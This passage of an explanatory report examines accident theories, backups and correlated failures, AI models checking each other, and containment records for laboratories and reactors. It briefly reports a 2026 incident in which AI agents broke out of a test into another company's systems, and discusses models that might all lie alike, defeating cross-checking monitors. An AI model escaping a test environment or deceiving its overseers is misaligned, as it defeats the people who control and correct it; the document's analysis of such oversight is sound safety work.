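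Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted this history better than the high-reliability school's. He also found that the military learned less from its mistakes than that school would predict, because units had reasons to hide incidents or describe them as successes. This is a serious problem for a theory that depends on learning, since units did not report honestly even under strict discipline and with enormous stakes.

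However, none of these near misses led to a nuclear explosion. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that Sagan's cases can be read as evidence either of luck or of a well-defended system. The details of each case help to some extent in deciding which. An officer flashing his headlights on a runway looks more like luck than a planned defence, whereas checking a warning against other radars is what the designers intended. But counting such episodes does not show how close any of them came to war.

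### Could any record refute Perrow?

Although a plane crash seems to support Perrow's theory, the theory is hard to test because it gives no accident rate or time limit. Even a long decline in plane crashes, which seems to support his critics, can always mean that the accident has not happened yet. Yampolskiy's advice to "just wait longer" has the same weakness because it also sets no time limit.

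Perrow's chart may also rest on circular reasoning. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, he admitted that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled some systems were partly from how often they had accidents. If air traffic control has few accidents, for example, an analyst may conclude that it cannot be very complex and then look for evidence of that. Perrow called this a "possible circularity" that he could not avoid. He had put power grids on the linear side of his chart, but the Iberian blackout of 2025 came from interactions that few people had expected, such as a measure against low frequency that raised the voltage. A defender of the theory could move grids to the complex side, and the theory would then appear to have predicted the blackout.

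Leveson and colleagues argue that where the chart does make predictions, they are often wrong. Commercial aircraft are in the dangerous corner but have a remarkably low accident rate, while mining is in a safer one and has always been dangerous. They also point out that Perrow rated manufacturing as safe, though it includes oil refineries and chemical plants, which are dangerous. This example is unfair, because Perrow made an exception of chemical plants and treated them as complex. The comparison with mining is not decisive either, because Perrow was trying to explain accidents that arise from unexpected interactions, and a rockfall can kill a miner without any such interaction.

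A proper test would measure complexity and coupling from the designs, before anyone looked at the accident records, then compare systems with similar hazards. Perrow suggested a similar test. Without such a test, it is reasonable to believe that complexity and tight coupling make accidents more likely, but not that they make accidents inevitable.

### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both schools wrongly assume that accidents begin when something breaks, so that reliable parts and reliable people would make a safe system. Accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", as she put it in the trade magazine *Control*.

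Her standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Its legs produced brief false signals when they unfolded during the descent, which engineers knew was normal. The software treated these signals as a sign that the craft had landed and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs, the software and the engines all met their specifications, but the designers had failed to consider how the legs and the software would affect each other.

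Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. An analyst begins with the losses to avoid and works out which conditions would prevent them. In a reactor, for example, water must always cover the core. The analyst then maps everyone and everything that can affect this condition, from valves and operators up to managers and regulators. Each level gives instructions to the one below, receives reports back, and acts according to its model of what is happening there. Accidents occur when a controller omits a necessary action, takes a harmful one, acts at the wrong time or stops too soon, often because its model is wrong.

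At Three Mile Island, the operators stopped adding water too soon because the panel showed the valve's power supply instead of its position. At a higher level, the supplier had received a warning about the same mistake and had not acted on it. A more reliable valve would have corrected neither problem. Leveson's approach applies feedback to the whole organisation, and that feedback fails for the same reasons as any other, such as a bad measurement or a late correction.

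This approach needs some foresight, but much less than the argument against controlling AI assumes. Dulac and colleagues observe that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink. An analyst who has identified a dangerous condition can often prevent it, or limit the damage, without listing all its causes.

Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous, but argue that engineers can usually choose how much of each to build in. Perrow mainly considered making systems safer by adding backups and protective devices. Engineers can also replace a toxic material with a harmless one, simplify the design, or separate its parts. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors with few links between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Perrow recognised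 that air traffic control had become less complex and less tightly coupled over time. However, simpler and more loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, so people may have to give up some performance for safety.

The same facts count against the high-reliability school. If air traffic control and peacetime carriers are loosely coupled, then, as Dulac and colleagues say, their safety supports Perrow's theory instead of refuting it. These organisations also had advantages that most lack. Their technology was well understood and changed slowly, safety was close to being their main purpose, and a peacetime carrier could cancel flights in bad weather with little loss. NASA, by contrast, had allowed the space shuttle to fly with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems among the just over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it.

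Even the sailor's power to stop a landing depends on favourable conditions. A carrier usually has little other traffic around it, so an aircraft that flies on is almost always safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may come too close to a plane taking off from a crossing runway. Letting junior staff stop an operation is a good safeguard only where stopping is safe.

Leveson's theory is open to some of the objections she raises against the others. After any accident, an investigator can find a missing control, so the theory's success in explaining past accidents is weak evidence for it. Better evidence would come from organisations that adopted such controls in advance and then had fewer accidents. One candidate is SUBSAFE, a programme the US Navy began in 1963 to check the work that keeps its submarines watertight. Kroll and colleagues report one loss since then, the *Scorpion*,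 which sank after the navy had shortened its overhaul and left out safety work to return it to service faster. This is an impressive record for complex vessels in a hostile environment, but it comes from a single programme that people cite because it succeeded. The main objection to the evidence from carriers is that they were also chosen for their success.

### Do these theories fit AI developers?

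If safety depends on the whole organisation, the behaviour of AI companies matters as well as the behaviour of their models. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that these companies are likely to drift towards failure even if nobody in them is careless or dishonest. *Normalisation of deviance* is the gradual acceptance of departures from safe practice because nothing bad has happened yet. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the booster seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. On the night before the launch in January 1986, the engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that launching was unsafe, when NASA should have required proof that it was safe.

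Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of this drift and illustrate them from Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX.

- Pressure to deliver makes safety checks look like obstacles.
- Past success creates false confidence.
- The division of work keeps information from the people who need it. They see this at Three Mile Island, where informal ways of handling small faults had become routine. The crew's acceptance of a hot pipe is a clear example.
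- Outside oversight loses its independence. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf, and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers' concerns.

Barkett and colleagues find all four in AI companies. The companies are racing each other, and they treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety. Safety researchers work apart from the people who decide on releases, and several have resigned publicly, saying that their companies put products ahead of safety. The companies also write, apply and enforce most of their own safety policies. Barkett and colleagues add that AI systems are harder to inspect than a rubber seal, and that the companies are young.

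This is plausible, but most of it is argument by analogy, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. They call their contribution conceptual and admit that they have no "smoking gun". One would expect resignations and revised policies from a company that was becoming careless, but also from one learning under difficult conditions. Barkett and colleagues also mention the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. That is strong evidence that a safeguard failed, but it doesn't show that people at OpenAI had gradually come to accept warning signs.

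Another limitation is that all three of their cases were disasters, so they can describe how drift leads to disaster but not how often it does. They left out companies that drifted but corrected themselves or were lucky. The high-reliability school made the opposite mistake, because it studied organisations with good records and could not show that less fortunate ones behaved differently. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of drift in every industry it covered, including aviation and healthcare. If drift is that common, we can't use it alone to predict which organisations will have a disaster.

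Kroll and colleagues also rely mainly on analogies with past disasters, but they include some cases in which AI systems caused harm. In one, American healthcare providers used a model to decide which patients needed extra care. Its developers had tried to avoid bias, but they used the past cost of a patient's treatment as a measure of how ill the patient was. In the United States, much less is spent on care for Black patients than for white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs even though nothing in the software had broken. This is direct evidence that AI systems can fail in the way Leveson describes, though it reveals little about how often they do or whether such failures are inevitable.

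Another case is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The company relied on a human driver to take over if the software made a mistake, but people who only monitor a machine tend to lose concentration. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues argue that she took the blame for a system that depended on her doing a job people do badly, much as many people blamed the operators at Three Mile Island.

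Kroll and colleagues recommend practices from high-reliability organisations, such as investigating small irregularities and looking for causes rather than someone to blame. These are sensible, but Leveson's criticism applies strongly here. Aircraft carrier crews had almost complete knowledge of a technology that changed slowly, whereas AI developers have only a limited understanding of how their models work and replace those models every few months. Kroll and colleagues also warn against relying on an official critic alone. In experiments, a person assigned to play devil's advocate had little effect on a group that knew the disagreement wasn't genuine.

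Barkett and colleagues propose getting better evidence from the revisions AI companies make to their published safety policies. If the companies are learning, the revisions should follow new safety findings and keep or strengthen the limits, but if they are drifting, the revisions should follow competitors' moves and loosen the limits. They leave this analysis to future work. It will need care, because companies release new models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a competitor's launch, whatever the reason for it.

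## Do backups protect a system from its own faults?

Perrow warned that extra safeguards can cause accidents. Engineers use them anyway, because a backup gives a system *fault tolerance*, the ability to keep working safely after a part fails. If backups always worked, a faultless design would matter much less. Backups work well when the units fail for unrelated reasons, but poorly against a mistake that all the units share.

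### Voting

In a common arrangement, three computers do the same calculation and a voter passes on the answer that at least two of them give. If each computer fails independently with probability p, and the voter never fails, the chance that two or three fail together is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

When p is one in 1,000, this is about three in a million. Three computers are no better than one when p is one half, and they are worse when p is higher.

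The computers also need repair. Suppose each lasts 1,000 hours on average and they fail at random. The first of the three will fail after 333 hours on average and the second after another 500, so a working majority lasts 833 hours on average, less than a single computer. Without repairs, voting helps only on missions much shorter than a computer's average life.

A plant's emergency shutdown system can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. The table is for hypothetical detectors that err independently. Each misses one danger in 1,000 and gives a false alarm on one quiet day in 100.

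| Who must call for a shutdown | Missed dangers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A single detector | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 50 |
| Both of two | about 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any two of three | about 3 in 1,000,000 | about 3 in 10,000 |

Voting is harder when the computers have no trusted voter and must agree among themselves. A faulty unit may send different values to different neighbours, for example when one receiver reads a weak electrical signal as a 1 and another reads it as a 0. Engineers call this a *Byzantine fault*, after a 1982 paper in which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease compared the computers to Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan by messenger.

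Three units cannot tolerate even one such fault. Suppose unit A sends an order to B and C, which then report to each other what they received. C received "open" from A, but B reports receiving "close". Either A sent different orders or B is misreporting, and C cannot determine which. C has to follow A's order in case B is the faulty unit, and B has to follow A's order for the same reason. If A is the faulty unit and sent different orders, C opens and B closes.

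A fourth unit, D, solves the problem. Each receiver now takes the majority of A's order and the two reports from the other receivers. If B misreports the order to C, A's order and D's report outvote it. If A is faulty, B, C and D all compare the same three orders and reach the same decision. In general, a system needs 3f + 1 units to survive f Byzantine faults, so four units survive one and seven survive two. Unforgeable digital signatures lower the number, because B can then no longer misreport what A signed.

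The guarantee holds whatever the faulty units do, even if they send the most misleading messages possible. But it fails if more than f units are faulty, and a mistake in a program that all four units run can affect all of them at once.

### What a shared cause does

Redundancy works best against random, independent faults, such as a worn-out pump or a memory chip hit by a cosmic ray. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study, points out that because spare hardware protects against physical wear, it doesn't follow that spare software will protect against design faults.

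Even a few common-cause failures can remove most of the benefit of a backup. Suppose a safety system has two channels, each of which fails once in 1,000 demands, and either channel is enough. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million demands. If 5 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 20,000 demands (0.05 × 0.001), which is 50 times as often.

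A third channel would hardly help if the shared cause disabled it too. The failure rate would stay at about one in 20,000, compared with one in a billion if the channels failed independently. Cutting the shared portion of failures from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would reduce the rate to about one in 90,000, so removing shared causes can improve reliability more than adding channels.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

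Copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so in the 1970s computer scientists proposed *N-version programming*, in which separate people or teams write N programs from one specification and the computer chooses among their outputs by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

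Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared each program's 241 results per case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

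Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at 99 per cent confidence. Eight programs failed at once in two of the cases.

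In a million tests, one program from Virginia failed 323 times and one from California failed 936 times. The California program failed every test that the Virginia program failed. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would most likely have had none in common.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student forgot that the angle at one of the points can be 180 degrees as well as 0. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem might be harder for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

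Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a pioneer of the method, and several of his former students objected that the programming was casual classroom work with too little testing. They also argued that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In a UCLA study of six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

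In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed in only 0.07 per cent of cases on average, a lower rate than any published for a UCLA experiment. They also said that the six-program study had never tested whether programs fail independently. Counting identical faults is not enough to test this, because programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. The study's 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs, written by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. After further analysis of the original 27 programs, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in working conditions would do little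 to prevent correlated failures.

The critics were right that small student programs may not represent industrial software, and Knight and Leveson had limited their own conclusion to the problem they studied. But the critics had no data to show that a stricter process would make failures independent.

Voting still made the system in the experiment more reliable. On average, a group of three programs failed in about 40 cases per million, compared with 700 for a single program, which is some 17 times fewer. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed in about one case per million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated its failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

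### Identical backups and identical updates

The first Ariane 5 rocket had two units for measuring its position and movement, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Both shut down about 37 seconds into the flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced this to the software trying to store a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed as a 16-bit signed integer. The number was larger than 32,767, the most that such an integer can hold.

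The software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they believed the values could not grow too large. The calculation was useful only before lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds afterwards to meet an Ariane 4 requirement that no longer applied.

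The backup failed first, and the active unit failed for the same reason within 72 milliseconds. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer used as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

The Board blamed a culture that considered only random hardware failures. If a unit has a hardware fault, it makes sense to shut it down and switch to the other. Here the hardware of both units was working, and shutting them down destroyed the rocket. The Board favoured assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

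In July 2024 a single fault disabled machines around the world. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent computers running its software new rules for detecting attacks. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that this type of rule had 21 input fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software had never read that field. One of the new rules required a particular value there, so the software read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

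Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices ran critical services. Having a spare computer with the same software did not protect against the fault.

CrowdStrike's checks had also failed together. The rules used in the automated tests accepted anything in the 21st field, as did the first rules the company released. The program that validated new rules was written to expect all 21 values. None of the several layers of checking tested whether the 21st value existed.

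### When backups make things worse

In a 2004 article on nuclear security, Scott Sagan argued that adding guards or other safeguards can make a system less safe. One reason is that every addition can itself fail or cause harm. The partial meltdown at the Fermi 1 reactor began when a metal plate added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant. An added guard may also work for a thief. If each guard has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so, a force of 50 has a nearly 5 per cent chance of including at least one who does.

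Sagan also argued that backups can make people less careful. Each of two inspectors may check less carefully because the other will also look. Managers may take greater risks because they feel protected. NASA had accepted damage to the shuttle's booster seals partly because there was a second seal behind each one, but cold weather stiffened both before Challenger's last launch.

These effects do not always outweigh the benefit of a backup. Airliners regularly land safely after losing one of two engines. Sagan's argument is strongest where each added backup brings a new way to cause harm, as an extra guard does, and where nobody can tell whether the others are doing their share.

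### What reduces shared failures

Engineers can look for shared causes of failure directly. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers study how parts could fail together and change the design accordingly, rather than relying on chance to make their designs fail differently. For instance, designers can keep backup generators apart so that one flood cannot disable them all. Flooding at Fukushima disabled most of the plant's backup generators.

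Backups with different designs also help, especially if the system has a safe state to fall back on. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two different programs and turned its signals red if their outputs differed. The system didn't have to identify which program was right, and it was unsafe only if both made the same dangerous mistake. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed for too long, the system disconnected, and the crew could land safely without it.

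Ariane 5 had no such safe state, because a rocket cannot stop in mid-air. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* therefore includes a rule that no sensor may stop sending its best available data. An estimate with some error would have been better than none.

CrowdStrike has since introduced staged release, in which new rules go to a small group of machines first and to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. If the faulty file had gone first to 1 per cent of the machines it reached, it would have crashed about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. Staged release works well for faults that appear at once, as this one did. But a fault that appears only after a month would pass through every stage if each lasted a day.

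### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Developers can use one AI model to check another's work, but the checker won't catch errors that both models make. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI agents that write and test programs. It used the same specification and tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 of which produced programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

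Across a million further cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs contained the same geometry error. They checked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by calculating the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can contain the points if they form an obtuse triangle.

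Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming is useful with coding agents. But one program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program. The worst groups of three still failed in 419 cases, because at least two of their members shared a fault.

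*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43 per cent of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. The figure was 27 per cent when all three programs came from the same model and 44 per cent when they came from at least two. Rewording the instructions made little difference. The best pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, but the stronger of the two scored 0.98 alone.

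Language models also tend to make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent. If their errors were independent, 15 models that were each right 75 per cent of the time would reach about 98 per cent by majority vote.

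Some of this agreement may come from flaws in the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models, made by competing companies, confidently gave some of the same wrong answers. It lists flawed questions and similar training among the possible reasons. The comparison covered only 46 questions, and some of the results were not statistically significant.

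It is unclear whether better models will be more independent checkers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' programs failed in more distinctive ways. The results may differ because the first study compared wrong answers and the second compared which tests a program failed. On a multiple-choice test, a strong model's few remaining errors may mostly be on questions with one very tempting wrong option.

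*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. If the result is 30 per cent, comparing the two models' answers will reveal no disagreement in 30 per cent of the cases that contain an error. Adding more models that make the same mistakes would not reveal those errors.

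These studies measure mistakes, not deception. A model that lied to the others would be a Byzantine fault, which a system of 3f + 1 units could outvote if no more than f of them lied. But copies of one model might all lie in the same situation, so four copies would offer little more protection than one. Models from different companies are a better choice, although they may share training data and suppliers. One contractor's error has already affected several AI laboratories. A proof checker or a test that runs the finished program has less in common with a language model than another language model does, but it can only check what someone has managed to specify.

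## How well has containment held for pathogens and reactors?

A barrier may still contain the effects of a fault that gets past every check and backup. Nuclear power plants and laboratories that study dangerous microbes both depend on such barriers. Yampolskiy argues that containment must never fail. Neither field has achieved that, although some barriers have held for decades and one held through a partial meltdown.

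### How a high-containment laboratory works

Laboratory biosafety levels run from BSL-1, for harmless microbes, to BSL-4, for microbes that cause severe disease and usually have no treatment or vaccine. Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026) describe the main features of BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*.

The work takes place in a safety cabinet that draws air away from the worker. Fans keep the pressure in the room lower than outside, so air flows in through any crack, and people enter through an airlock. Outgoing air passes through a fine filter. A filter that meets the usual American standard stops at least 99.97 per cent of the particles that are hardest to catch. Two in a row should therefore let through about one in 11 million of these particles, if no air leaks round the filters. In a BSL-4 laboratory, workers also wear sealed suits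 with their own air supply or reach into sealed cabinets through built-in gloves.

Solid waste leaves through a steam steriliser built into the wall, with a door on each side, only one of which can be open at a time. Heat or chemicals treat the liquid waste. Workers change their clothes and often shower on the way out, and those who handle animal diseases must then keep away from farms for several days. As with other backups, these layers protect well only if they don't fail together.

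### Four escapes

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, fell ill with smallpox. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. She died in September and is the last person known to have died of the disease. Her mother also caught it but survived. A government inquiry concluded that the virus came from the laboratory and had probably travelled up a service duct. When the safety regulator prosecuted the university, the defence disputed this route and the court acquitted the university. The Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills' *Sixth Report* treats the escape as established, but the route remains uncertain.

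On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues later found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant that day. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. Ken Alibek, a former manager in the Soviet weapons programme, wrote that one shift had removed a clogged exhaust filter and the next had started work without replacing it. He was not there, and no published plant record confirms his account.

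Laboratory workers caught SARS, a severe respiratory disease, after the 2003 epidemic had ended. Garbuglia and colleagues count six such infections, one each in Singapore and Taiwan and four in Beijing. They date all six to 2003, but the Beijing infections came in 2004. The student infected in Singapore was working with West Nile virus samples, and nobody had noticed that they were contaminated with SARS virus. The researcher in Taiwan was cleaning up spilled waste in a maximum-containment (BSL-4) laboratory. In Beijing, staff took virus into an ordinary laboratory because they believed a treatment had killed it, but nobody had properly checked that the treatment worked. The Beijing outbreak spread beyond the laboratory that spring and reached nine people in all, and one infected researcher's mother died.

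In the summer of 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, in north-western China, treated its exhaust gas with expired disinfectant. Live *Brucella* bacteria escaped with the gas and infected people at a neighbouring veterinary institute and in the surrounding area. Garbuglia and colleagues report 10,528 cases by the end of November 2020. Brucellosis can cause months of fever and joint pain but seldom kills. It rarely passes between people, so nearly all the victims must have caught it from the leak.

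### Pirbright, 2007

On 3 August 2007 tests confirmed foot-and-mouth disease on a cattle farm in Surrey, England. The disease rarely affects people, but a 2001 epidemic in British livestock had cost about £8 billion. The strain was not thought to be circulating in nature, but three organisations worked with it a few kilometres away at Pirbright: the Institute for Animal Health, a public research laboratory; Merial, a vaccine company; and Stabilitech, a small company in the Institute's laboratories. In *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, Spratt (2007) had very little doubt that the virus came from either the Institute's premises or Merial's. Genetic sequencing could not show which, because the outbreak virus differed from Merial's stock at five positions and from the Institute's at six.

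The most elaborate safeguards seem to have worked. The Health and Safety Executive's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007) reports no evidence that the air filters or solid waste disposal failed, or that staff released the virus deliberately. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably escaped through the drains.

The Institute and Merial each disinfected their liquid waste and sent it through shared pipes to a final treatment plant, where caustic soda killed any remaining virus before the waste entered the sewer. The first disinfection was never expected to kill all the virus. This hardly mattered at the Institute, because it handled small amounts, but Merial had just produced 12,000 litres of virus for vaccine. Nobody had tested how well the disinfectant worked on the cell debris left over from production. Merial's site director thought that up to 10 per cent of the virus might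 remain in this debris. Spratt calculated that if disinfection destroyed 99.99 per cent of it, about a billion infectious units would still enter the pipe. The treatment plant could have destroyed them, but it was at the far end of the pipe, so they could still escape through a leak on the way.

Most of the pipes were clay, and some were about 50 years old. A survey found misaligned joints, corrosion, tree roots growing through the pipework and manholes that didn't seal. These defects would not have been a major concern in an ordinary drain, but Defra, the environment department that licensed both laboratories, classed the pipes as part of the high-containment area. The parties had been writing to one another about replacing the pipes since 2003. Progress was slow because they disagreed over the cost and Merial's share of the responsibility, and because there were plans to rebuild the whole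 site.

Spratt thought that the pipe from Merial had probably leaked for months or years without causing an outbreak. But in July 2007, exceptionally heavy rain may have brought virus to the surface, or a manhole may have overflowed, while builders were driving heavy vehicles over the same ground. Lorries carrying uncovered soil from the site used the same lane that the farmer took to his cattle. This sequence is the most likely explanation, but investigators had no direct evidence of live virus in the waste or the soil, and Spratt warned that the cause might never be established.

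The combination was unusual, as Perrow's theory would predict, but people already knew about most of the weaknesses. Merial's site director and Defra's regulator both thought it very likely that live virus was entering the pipe. The Institute's biological safety officer did not know, although the Institute ran the treatment plant. Anderson (2008), in *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007*, found that people at Defra knew of the danger but had not formally raised it with anyone more senior, so the department accepted it as a "tacit risk". Defra's routine inspections did not test any equipment. Anderson described a "creeping degradation of standards", which is close to what Vaughan found at NASA before the Challenger disaster.

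Anderson counted eight infected premises over 58 days and 2,160 slaughtered animals, many of them healthy. Gubbins, Wilesmith and colleagues (2008) report that officials culled 1,578 animals on the infected farms and confirmed infection in 278. The government banned livestock movements across Great Britain within hours of the first positive test, which probably helped keep the outbreak small. But the chief veterinary officer declared it over on 8 September, and a farmer reported a new suspected case three days later.

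In November a faulty valve at Merial again released live virus into the drains. This time the drains contained it, because the government had insisted on repairs before renewing Merial's licence. The Institute also told Anderson that nobody had informed it that Merial had resumed vaccine production.

### How often do pathogens escape?

Researchers lack good figures for the number of escapes and for the number of laboratories or workers that could have caused one, and they need both to calculate an escape rate. Garbuglia and colleagues cite one count of 110 BSL-4 laboratories, another of 69 that includes some under construction, and a World Health Organization figure of 43. Most countries do not require laboratories to report accidents. According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, all earlier lists of events are incomplete, partly because they draw on case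 studies that rely on self-reporting.

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) draws on public reports of 309 infections, eight deaths and 16 escapes. It attributes 69 per cent of the infections to known or suspected procedural errors. Half of the infections came from one type of *Salmonella*, and only three involved the most dangerous group of pathogens, so the figures provide little evidence about high-containment laboratories.

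The count also misses many cases. It includes three infections in Canada in almost 22 years, but *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infection in six years. Canada has a mandatory reporting system, and the worldwide search must have missed at least six of the nine. A later review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues), found 712 infections worldwide between 2000 and 2024. That is more than twice as many as Blacksell and colleagues found, for a period only about three years longer, but much of the increase probably reflects a wider search.

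*Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, by Dhawan, Lim and colleagues, has the newest dataset. It covers 1,126 incidents, with 81 deaths and 148 outbreaks of at least five cases. Incidents at higher-containment facilities were less likely to lead to deaths or outbreaks, while leaks in wastewater or air contributed to both. Outbreaks are more likely to be reported than minor incidents such as a pricked finger, so probably fewer than 13 per cent of all incidents lead to an outbreak.

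Mandatory reporting gives more reliable rates. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) records 40 exposures, or 3.8 per 100 active licences, and two suspected infections. For the United States, *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010, with 11 infections, no deaths and no spread to other people. In 2010, 10,639 people had approved access to the dangerous agents concerned. If the number was similar throughout those seven years, about one worker in 6,800 was infected each year. That is a good record for the workers, but 11 infections are too few to establish the risk to everyone else. Even if 24 per cent of such infections spread to another person, there would be a 5 per cent chance that none of the 11 would spread.

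### The smallpox stocks

Stored smallpox virus has caused no known outbreak since the one in Birmingham, England, in 1978. The World Health Organization persuaded other laboratories to destroy their stocks or hand them over, and since 1984 only two sites have officially held the virus, one in the United States and one in Russia. Most of the gain in safety probably came from having fewer places to guard.

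Two sites have each gone 42 years without an outbreak, or 84 site-years in total. By the 3/t rule, this record supports an upper limit of one outbreak per 28 site-years. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone cannot show that.

The official list of stocks was also incomplete. In 2014, staff found boxes containing vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured government storeroom near Washington. Garbuglia and colleagues report that the boxes also held dengue, influenza and unlabelled samples, in vials dated from 1946 to 1964. Some of the smallpox virus was still alive. Nobody is known to have caught it, but for decades its containment had depended on the vials staying intact and unopened.

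### Three reactors

A power reactor has several barriers, one inside another. Metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel or pressure tubes hold the fuel and its cooling water, and in most designs a containment structure surrounds them. The table compares what happened to that outer barrier in the three best-known accidents. Iodine-131 is a radioactive substance that collects in the thyroid gland, and a terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second. The figures for Chernobyl and Fukushima are United Nations estimates.

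| | Outer barrier | What happened to it | Iodine-131 released (terabecquerels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three Mile Island, 1979** | Large steel-lined concrete building | Held, though some gas left through connected pipes | Less than 1 |
| **Chernobyl, 1986** | Strong compartments round some of the pipes, but an ordinary hall above the reactor | Explosion destroyed the hall | About 1,760,000 |
| **Fukushima Daiichi, 2011** | Compact steel vessels inside concrete | Overheated and leaked after the plant lost power | 100,000–500,000 |

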